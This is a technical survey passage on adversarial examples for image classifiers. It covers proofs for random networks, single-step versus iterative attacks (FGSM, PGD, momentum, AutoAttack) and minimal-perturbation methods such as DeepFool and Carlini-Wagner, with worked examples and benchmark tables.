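Several theorems prove that a gradient step changes the label on most networks before training. They assume that the weights are independent random numbers, the label is the sign of a single output f(x), and x is a fixed input, usually scaled to an ℓ2 length of √d. The basic mechanism appears in a linear function f(x) = w·x whose weights have variance 1/d. The size of the output and the length of the gradient are then both about 1, so a step of length about 1 changes the sign. That step is 1/√d of the input's length, or 3.6% for an MNIST digit and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

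In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) prove that random ReLU networks have adversarial examples at this distance, up to logarithmic factors. Their attack follows the gradient continuously or in many small steps, rather than in a single step, and the proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that one step is enough for networks with one hidden layer. For smooth activations, they show that the output and the gradient stay roughly constant in size as the input dimension d grows, while the Hessian shrinks like 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore changes by a vanishing fraction over a step of constant length. ReLU units have no second derivative at their kinks, so this argument fails for them. Instead, they compare gradients at points a whole step apart and show that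 only a small share of the units can switch on or off between those points.

Their bound on the length of the step is proportional to √ln(1/γ), where γ is the probability that the attack fails, so cutting that probability from 10% to 0.1% lengthens the bound by a factor of only 1.7. They also tested 100 random networks on 100 inputs each, looking for the shortest step along the gradient that changed the sign of the output. For networks with one hidden layer, more than 50 input dimensions and more than 50 hidden units, they always found such a step, and its average length hardly depended on the number of dimensions or units. Deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, behaved similarly but had to be larger before the attack always worked.

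Later theorems cover more architectures. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) treats deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width, so its result includes networks wide enough to behave like Gaussian processes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the one-step result to convolutional networks. Daniely had already proved in 2025 that adversarial examples exist in these networks, but at a larger distance and without a method for finding them.

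| Theorem | Random network | Condition on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the last | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also more than about d log² d | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
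| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | No upper limit | One step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth, smooth activations | Layers do not widen too much | One step |

The one-step theorems are about the ℓ2 gradient step, whereas FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. The difference is minor for the networks that Bubeck and colleagues study, which they prove are nearly linear in every direction around x. The gradient of a random network has roughly Gaussian entries, so a sign step has about 80% of the effect of an ℓ2 gradient step of the same ℓ2 length and must be about 25% longer to match it. Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity only along the gradient, so this argument doesn't extend their theorem to FGSM.

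Montanari and Wu also give an example in which the scale of the input matters. Suppose each unit outputs zero unless its input exceeds 1. If the image's norm is much smaller than √d, almost every unit receives an input far below 1, and a small perturbation leaves the output unchanged.

Depth also limits the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, because its bound on the size of the perturbation grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also show that if the depth grows as a high enough power of d, a random network computes a nearly constant function and has no adversarial examples. Their proof requires layers far wider than those used in practice. The narrowest layer must have at least (Cℓ ln d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max the largest width and C a constant. Even if C = 1, a network with one hidden layer would need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ inputs. Because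 the theorem describes networks that grow without limit, the experiments by Bubeck and colleagues are better evidence for networks of ordinary size.

### What the theorems imply for trained networks

All these proofs rely on the randomness of the weights, which training removes by making the weights depend on the data and on one another. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Not all of them can, since training on single-step perturbations can produce networks that resist one-step attacks but fail against attacks with several steps, as Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge.

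Montanari and Wu describe a 2022 theorem by Vardi and colleagues about trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If training ends with every training example correctly classified, and there are at most √d examples, where d is the input dimension, then the network is not robust. For MNIST, √d is 28 and the training set has 60,000 digits, so the theorem doesn't apply to the networks that people usually attack.

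In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones on MNIST. They scaled each image to a length of 28 and attacked 1,000 digits by gradient descent. For most digits, they found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units, which is the order of magnitude that the random-weight theorems predict. But the attack took many steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether one step would have been enough.

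An evaluator therefore cannot use the theorems to determine whether a failed single step means that a trained network is robust. The evaluator has to either take several steps, recomputing the gradient at each one, or try another attack.

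## Repeating the step: iterative attacks under a fixed budget

An attacker can take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new point and repeat, rather than rely on one gradient for the whole budget ε. Each step solves the same linear problem as FGSM, but within a distance α of the current point instead of the full ε, so the linear approximation only has to hold over α. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass.

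### The basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It starts from δ = 0 and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the loss gradient g at the current point x + δ.
2. Add α sign(g) to δ.
3. Project the result onto the budget: clip each entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and each pixel of x + δ to its legal range.

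Under an ℓ2 budget, the step is α g/‖g‖₂, and the attacker scales any δ longer than ε back to length ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop, usually starting from a random point within the budget. It is called "descent" because it minimizes the negative of the loss, which is equivalent to maximizing the loss.

A case with two pixels illustrates what the repetition gains. Suppose a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) raises the loss by

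0.9δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − δ₁δ₂

with a max-norm budget of 1, and the label changes once the loss has risen by 1. The gradient is (0.9 − δ₂, 0.2 − δ₁). At the original image it is (0.9, 0.2), so FGSM moves both pixels up to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a gain of 1.1, but the actual gain is 0.1 and the attack fails. Steps of 0.25 take a different route:

| Step | δ | Signs of the gradient there | Gain in loss |
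|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | +, + | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | +, − | 0.21 |
| 2 | (0.50, 0) | +, − | 0.45 |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | +, − | 0.81 |
| 4 | (1, −0.50) | +, − | 1.30 |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | +, − | 1.50 |
| 6 | (1, −1) | +, − | 1.70 |

Once the first pixel has moved past 0.2, the second pixel's slope changes sign and the attack starts moving that pixel in the opposite direction. The attack changes the label at step 4 and reaches the true maximum at step 6. On real networks, the gradient's direction can change much more than this. Mądry and colleagues found damaging perturbations for which g·δ is negative, so the linear approximation at x predicts that they would lower the loss.

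### Step size, number of steps and restarts

Recomputing the gradient doesn't help if the steps are too large. With steps of 1, the two-pixel attack goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both slopes are negative, so the next step returns it to (0, 0) and the cycle repeats forever.

Steps that are too small or too few leave part of the budget unused. In the table, four steps of ε/4 are just enough to reach the edge if the sign never changes, but the second pixel moved the wrong way on one step and is only at −0.5 after four. To allow for some of these reversals, Kurakin and colleagues took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps of one brightness level per pixel, which is 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels.

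With a random start, the steps must cover a greater total distance, because a pixel may begin at one edge of the budget and have to cross to the other, a distance of 2ε. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, used a software default step size of 2.5ε/K for K steps, which totals 2.5ε and is always enough to cross. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so a pixel whose perturbation starts at −0.3 can get no further than 0.1.

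PGD does not always converge to the optimal perturbation as the number of steps grows, although Goodwin and colleagues write that it does. In the two-pixel case, steps of 0.25 from a start at (−0.5, 0.5) lead to (−1, 1), where the gain is only 0.3 and the gradient pushes both pixels against their limits, so further steps change nothing. Attackers therefore run PGD from several random starts and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

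Such traps seem to matter less on real networks than one might expect. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points within the budget, but with similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much better maxima than PGD does. Still, restarts did lower accuracy on the MNIST network that they had trained on PGD examples, which classified 98.8% of unperturbed digits correctly:

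| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Gradients per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3 |

With a single step, FGSM finds errors on 4.4% of the digits. The longest attack, which uses 2,000 gradients, finds errors on 10.7%, more than twice as many.

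### One step against many on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 architectures with ε = 8 levels and PGD steps of 2 levels. The wide network has ten times as many filters per layer as the simple one. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 test images classified correctly.

| Network and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
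| Wide, ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Simple, trained on PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide, trained on PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

On the ordinary networks, FGSM leaves about 30% of images correctly classified when hardly any can withstand seven steps. On the networks trained on PGD, FGSM overestimates robust accuracy by 8 to 10 points compared with 20 steps. The single step is thus a much better approximation on the PGD-trained networks, although it still isn't accurate enough to rank two defences that differ by a few points. (For networks trained on FGSM examples it is useless, since they score above 90% under FGSM and zero under PGD.)

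Taking a small random step before FGSM lowers accuracy on the ordinary networks by about 8 points, to 19.6% and 25.1%, but raises it by about 4 points on the PGD-trained ones. One plausible reason is that the gradient at x is misleading on the ordinary networks, so moving away from x first helps the attack, while on the PGD-trained networks the random step only wastes part of the perturbation budget.

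Computing 20 gradients per image takes little compute in an evaluation, but iterative attacks slow training considerably because they run on every batch. Goodwin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 150 passes over the data on two GPUs, which took 1.2 hours without an attack and 9.1 hours with seven-step PGD. This is close to the expected eightfold increase, since each batch needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights.

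### An iterated attack that hardly improves on one step

On ImageNet, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that the benefit of iterating depended heavily on the label. They attacked an ordinary Inception v3, which classified about 78% of unperturbed images correctly:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
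| Iterated, least likely class | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterated, true class | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |

At ε = 16, repeating the least-likely-class step lowers accuracy from 29.5% after one step to 0.7%. Taking 20 steps away from the true class instead leaves accuracy at 25.9%, so the network still correctly classifies a third of the images it originally got right.

Iterating with the true label does not always lead to this result. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran ten such steps at the same ε on an Inception v3 and fooled it on all 1,000 images, which it had classified correctly before the attack. In a smaller test by Kurakin and colleagues, the true-label attack left all four of their networks with accuracies of 21% to 27%. The cause is therefore more likely to be something that their experiments shared, such as the code or the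 training method, than a peculiarity of one network.

Saturation, the rounding of a confident network's loss gradient to zero, is a good candidate explanation. The attack never changes an image whose gradient is zero, however many steps it takes, whereas aiming for a target label keeps the gradient large. After the true-class attack at ε = 16, the network ranks the true class first for 25.9% of images and in its top five for 28.8%. So the attack nearly always either pushes the true class out of the top five or leaves the image correctly classified, which is also what one would expect if some images never changed.

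*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated saturation on a different network, a CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD were ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change any predicted label, made the same attack far more effective.

But there is evidence against saturation on Inception v3. Kurakin and colleagues trained their networks with label smoothing by default, which discourages the extreme confidence that saturation requires. They don't explain the 25.9% or report how many gradients were zero, so saturation remains an unproven explanation. Someone with the original network could test it by counting zero gradients among the surviving images, or by repeating the attack with the gap in logits as its objective.

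### Transfer from one network to another

Kurakin and colleagues found that single-step perturbations transferred better than iterated ones. They computed perturbations at ε = 16 on each of four Inception networks and tested them on the other three. The table gives averages over the twelve pairs, with the range in brackets.

| Attack | Of images that fooled the source, % that also fooled the target | Target's error rate on all perturbed images, % |
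|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54 (47–59) | 51 (45–55) |
| Iterated, true class | 39 (30–46) | 46 (40–51) |
| Iterated, least likely class | 12 (9–15) | 31 (27–35) |

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's particular weights. The iterated least-likely-class attack fools the source network on more than 99% of images, but raises the target network's error rate only about 10 percentage points above its normal level of roughly 20%.

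FGSM's lead over the iterated true-class attack is 15 points in the first column of figures but only 5 in the second. The first column excludes images that failed to fool the source network. FGSM fails more often, so its remaining images are probably easier to misclassify on any network. The first column applies to an attacker who can test each image on the source before sending it, and the second to one who has to submit every image.

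On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed, and the iterative attack transfers better than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues transferred perturbations between independently trained copies of the same ordinary network. The simple network's accuracy was 32.9% under FGSM and 6.6% under seven-step PGD, while the wide network's was 21.3% and 0.0%. Using the same architecture for source and target can't be the whole explanation, because two of the Inception networks also differed only in their random initialisation and the order of their training images. PGD's larger steps (a quarter of ε instead of a sixteenth), its random start and the smaller number of classes may all contribute, but no experiment separates their effects.

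The zero is also suspicious because a transferred attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, and PGD with full access to a wide network's weights left 4.1% of images correctly classified. The two copies may differ, or zero gradients may have weakened the white-box attack here as well.

Neither attack transfers well from an ordinary network to one trained on PGD examples. The wide PGD-trained network classified 87.3% of images correctly without an attack, 85.8% under FGSM perturbations from a simple ordinary network, and 86.4% under PGD perturbations from the same source. When the perturbations came from another wide PGD-trained network, accuracy fell to 67.0% under FGSM and 64.2% under PGD. Testing a robust network with perturbations from an undefended one therefore reveals very little about its robustness.

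### Momentum

Dong and colleagues made iterative attacks transfer better by adding momentum, so that each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one:

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁, then δ ← δ + α sign(m)

The decay factor μ sets how much past gradients count. At μ = 0 the attack is the basic iterative method. At μ = 1, which worked best for transfer, all past gradients count equally after each is divided by its ℓ1 norm. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified when the attacker computes perturbations on Inception v3 at ε = 16, with ten steps for both iterative attacks.

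| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Iterated FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Momentum roughly doubles the transfer rate of the iterated attack without weakening it on the source network. Dong and colleagues offer two explanations. Steadier directions may carry the attack past small regions of error that exist only in the source network. They may also make the perturbation larger in ℓ2, since the step size is ε/10 and a pixel moves the full 16 levels only if all ten steps have the same sign. If three of the ten go the other way, the pixel moves only 6.4 levels. Part of the gain could therefore come from using more of the budget, and measuring how much would require a comparison at equal ℓ2 size.

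Momentum can also slow an attack down when the gradient changes direction. In the two-pixel case, four steps of 0.25 with μ = 1 end at (1, 0) with a gain of 0.9, compared with 1.3 without momentum. The early gradients outweigh the later ones, so the second pixel reverses direction too late.

Even without momentum, the iterated attack transfers better than FGSM when the attacker uses several source networks at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three ordinary networks, attacked the average and tested the result on a fourth. With Inception v3 as the fourth, FGSM fooled it on 45.7% of images, the iterated attack on 72.1% and the momentum version on 87.9%. The iterated attack also beat FGSM when each of the other three networks was the target. The advice to use single-step perturbations for transfer therefore applies at most to an attacker with a single source network and no momentum.

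Later methods gather gradients from more places. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) adds up gradients from several points along the previous step's direction, so each step needs one gradient computation per point. In *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, Wang, Yan and Wei (2022) also combine information from different regions of the image, and report transfer rates about 10% higher on average than those of earlier methods.

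### Automatic step sizes and AutoAttack

A badly chosen step size can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε and decides whether to halve it at fixed checkpoints, which for 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. It also uses a form of momentum that carries a quarter of the previous move into the next one.

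If we ignore momentum, Auto-PGD would start on the two-pixel example by jumping between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only half of those jumps raise the loss, so it would halve the step size to 1 at iteration 22. It would then bounce between (1, 1) and (0, 0) and halve the step size again, to 0.5, at iteration 41. From (1, 1), steps of 0.5 lead through (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, −0.5) to the maximum at (1, −1).

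Croce and Hein also replace the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio,

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so large logits alone can't make an overconfident network appear robust. The formula needs at least three classes.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 networks trained to resist max-norm attacks, the best fixed-step PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy loss, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0%. With the logit-ratio loss, the averages were 50.5% and 48.5%.

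AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps;
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the logit ratio, with 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes;
- FAB, a minimal-norm attack, with 100 steps for each of the same number of target classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

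An image that survives everything thus takes about 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 further forward passes, compared with one gradient for FGSM.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without randomised components. The measured robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. For many networks, the first attack in the ensemble, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, would have been almost enough. It reduced the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues to 44.8%, compared with 44.0% for the full ensemble. On one of the defences, however, it left robust accuracy at 89.5%, while the full ensemble reduced it to zero. The extra computation mainly guards against such failures, since an evaluator doesn't know beforehand which attack will fail.

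Square Attack did best on MNIST, reducing the accuracy of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues to 88.6%, against 90.6% for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. Attacks that use gradients therefore miss some of that network's errors. This is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD, which covers only such attacks. The reason may be the network's first layer, which they found had learned to output zero for pixels below a threshold. The gradient for such a pixel is zero even if a larger change to it would affect the network's output.

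*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark, citing its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diversity of attacks. The paper runs it at several max-norm budgets on 1,024 validation images. With that many images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so differences of a point or two between separately tested networks could be due to chance.

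On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 44.0% under the full AutoAttack ensemble, a gap of 12 points. On their MNIST network, the figures were 95.6% and 88.5%, a gap of 7. These comparisons combine results from a 2017 paper and a 2020 paper, which report slightly different clean accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network. Neither gap can be used to correct FGSM results on a newer network, because the difference between one step and many depends strongly on how the network was trained.

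## Searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the label

Each accuracy so far was measured at a single perturbation budget. A minimal-norm attack instead estimates how far each image is from the nearest wrong label, and two networks can rank differently on the two measures. Suppose network A's four test images each need a perturbation of 3 brightness levels to change their label, while network B's need 1, 1, 8 and 8. At a budget of 2 levels, A classifies all four images correctly and B only two. At 4 levels, A gets none right and B still gets two.

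### Accuracy as a function of the budget

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify x, and let ρ(ε) be the robust accuracy at budget ε, which is the share of test images with d(x) > ε. The median d(x) is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. The area under the curve ρ(ε) is the mean d(x), because each of the n images adds 1/n to the curve's height until ε reaches that image's d(x). In the example, the area is 3 for A and 4.5 for B, so B has the larger mean distance although A has higher robust accuracy at small budgets.

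The distances an attack finds are only upper bounds on d(x), so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve at every ε.

The accuracy curves of real networks also cross. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured 30 networks, nearly all trained to resist attack. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack leaves 71.1% accuracy on a network trained against max-norm perturbations and 58.9% on one trained against three norms at once. But the second network's accuracy falls more slowly at larger budgets, and the area under its curve is about 1.5% larger. As the ℓ2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. The ranking also depends on the norm, since the network with the largest area under its max-norm curve came 16th under ℓ2.

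Ranking networks by area avoids choosing an ε, but it also counts budgets that may not matter to the evaluator. An evaluator who cares only about changes of up to 2 levels should prefer A to B, whatever their mean distances.

### A line search along the FGSM direction

The attacker can estimate d(x) with the least computation by finding the smallest ε that changes the label along the FGSM direction, which requires only one gradient.

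The estimate is only an upper bound, because the nearest point with a wrong label may lie off the line. In the three-class example from Robey and colleagues, FGSM moves only the second coordinate and has to change it by 1.0 to reach the boundary. Changing both coordinates by 0.5 also reaches it, so the line search gives twice the true max-norm distance. A bisection may also miss the first crossing if the label changes and then changes back along the line.

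### One step of DeepFool with numbers

The attack in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the one-step margin formula repeatedly, with fresh gradients each time. Let y be the label that the network gives the unaltered image, m_k = z_y − z_k the logit gap to rival k, and u_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y the direction in which that gap shrinks fastest. One iteration under the ℓ2 norm has three parts:

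1. Compute the distance m_k/‖u_k‖₂ to each rival's linearised boundary.
2. Pick the rival with the smallest distance.
3. Add m_k u_k/‖u_k‖₂² to δ.

The attack stops when the label changes. Its max-norm version takes the corresponding signed steps.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the network gives it logits of 2, 1 and 0, so it predicts class 1. Let u₂ = (3, 4) and u₃ = (−12, 16).

| Rival | Logit gap | ℓ2 norm of u | Distance |
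|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Class 3 | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |

DeepFool moves toward class 3, although class 2 has the higher logit. The step is (2/400) × (−12, 16) = (−0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.10.

If the logits were linear, classes 1 and 3 would now tie. Suppose that, because of curvature, the logit for class 3 is still 0.5 below that for class 1, the new u₃ is (−6, 8), and class 2 is still farther away. The second step adds (0.5/100) × (−6, 8) = (−0.03, 0.04), which brings the total perturbation to (−0.09, 0.12), with a length of 0.15. Since the steps aim only for the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across.

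With two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. It converges quickly but isn't guaranteed to find the zero nearest to x, because each step takes the shortest route from the current point rather than from x. It also stops at the first wrong label it reaches, without trying to shorten the perturbation.

### DeepFool's results against FGSM and L-BFGS

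Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the penalised L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
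| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

The first four networks were timed on a laptop and the ImageNet networks on a graphics card. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. It ran at least 30 times as fast as L-BFGS and still found slightly smaller perturbations, even though L-BFGS minimises the distance explicitly.

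FGSM took between a tenth and a quarter of DeepFool's time, but its perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times as large. That range exaggerates FGSM's weakness because the ℓ2 norm puts a sign step at a disadvantage and because FGSM had to use one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images. An image that needed only a tenth of that ε still counted at full size. In the max norm, FGSM's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large as those from DeepFool's max-norm version on the four smaller networks, though the single ε inflates those ratios too.

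The choice of attack can also change a conclusion about a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM estimates overstated the improvement and did not show a loss of robustness after the first pass over the data, which the DeepFool estimates did show.

### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Carlini and Wagner make the size of the perturbation part of what the optimiser minimises. For a target class t and the ℓ2 norm, they solve

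minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f = max(largest other logit − z_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, their usual setting, f is the amount by which the target's logit trails the largest other logit, and it stays at zero once the target leads. A positive κ makes the optimiser continue until the target leads by κ, which gives a more confident error. As in the L-BFGS attack, a constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms, but here it multiplies the classification term instead of the distance.

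The two-pixel example shows how c affects the perturbation. Let the target be class 3, with a gap m of 2 and u = (−12, 16), and let the logits be linear. While the target's logit is below the highest logit, the minimum is at δ = cu/2. With c = 0.005, δ is (−0.03, 0.04), which is halfway to the boundary. At c = 2m/‖u‖₂² = 0.01, δ reaches the boundary, and every larger c gives the same δ because f stops falling there. Cross-entropy would continue to fall beyond the boundary, so a larger c would give a larger perturbation.

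On a real network, too large a c also causes harm with the logit gap. The optimiser's early steps then reduce the gap without limiting the distance, and it may end at a boundary point far from x. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. They use a modified binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of objectives, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimiser steps each, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target.

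Cross-entropy makes a good c almost impossible to find, because its gradient grows so much during the attack. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the attack is therefore about 500,000 times too large by the end.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven objectives on MNIST with randomly chosen targets. Cross-entropy and the logit gap both reached every target, with mean ℓ2 perturbation sizes of 4.35 and 3.47 respectively. The gap in probabilities reached only 44% of the targets. Xie and colleagues later found the probability gap to be the strongest loss under a fixed perturbation budget. The two results are compatible because signed PGD steps don't depend on the length of the gradient, while a penalty method has to balance that length against the distance term, so a vanishing gradient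 can stop it.

### Keeping the pixels valid

To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner optimise a new variable w, which can take any real value, and set

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

A w_i of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5 (mid-grey), and a w_i of 2 gives 0.98 (nearly white). A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite w_i, so the range is stretched very slightly.

With the substitution, the attack can use Adam, an optimiser with momentum, without a clipping step that changes the image outside the optimiser's own updates. But the substitution adds little to the attack's strength. With the logit gap and random targets, ordinary clipping after every step gave a mean perturbation size of 3.41, compared with 3.47 for the substitution. Putting the clipping inside the objective was worse, at 4.11, because a pixel pushed past its limit then has zero gradient and can get stuck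 there.

The max norm needs another change to the attack, because a penalty on ‖δ‖∞ affects only the pixel with the largest change. The optimiser reduces that change while others grow, and it oscillates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise the sum of max(|δ_i| − τ, 0), which includes every change larger than a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth each time the optimiser brings all the changes below it. Their printed formula has δ_i in place of |δ_i|, which would let the attack darken pixels without penalty.

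### How much smaller the perturbations are

Carlini and Wagner compared this attack with FGSM and iterated FGSM, this time searching for the smallest successful ε on each image. They report results for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest one. The table gives the mean max-norm of the perturbation over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

| Data and target | Carlini and Wagner | FGSM | Iterated FGSM |
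|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 (100%) | 0.22 (100%) | 0.14 (100%) |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 (100%) |
| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 (100%) | none (0%) | 0.26 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.0078 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 (100%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 (100%) | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 (100%) |
| ImageNet, easiest | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
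| ImageNet, random | 0.006 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| ImageNet, hardest | 0.01 (100%) | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) |

FGSM does fairly well when the attacker will accept any wrong label, with perturbations about 1.6 times as large as Carlini and Wagner's on the two smaller datasets. When the attacker wants a particular label, FGSM often fails at every ε, and its mean perturbation sizes make it look better than it is because they leave out the failures. The easiest ImageNet case doesn't show which attack is better, because 0.004 is one brightness level, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record.

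Iterating the sign step removes most of the difference. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the perturbations from iterated FGSM are within about 20% of the size of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and in one case they are smaller. Carlini and Wagner's claim to find closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks for every norm and dataset is therefore too strong for the max norm. Their advantage is large only on ImageNet, with random or hard targets.

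Their ℓ2 attack does much better than DeepFool:

| Data | Carlini and Wagner, mean ℓ2 size | DeepFool, mean ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

Both attacks succeed on every image, but Carlini and Wagner get their figures by attacking every wrong class in turn (100 sampled classes on ImageNet) and keeping the result closest to the original image. They estimate that their ℓ2 and max-norm attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

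### Cheaper attacks without a penalty constant

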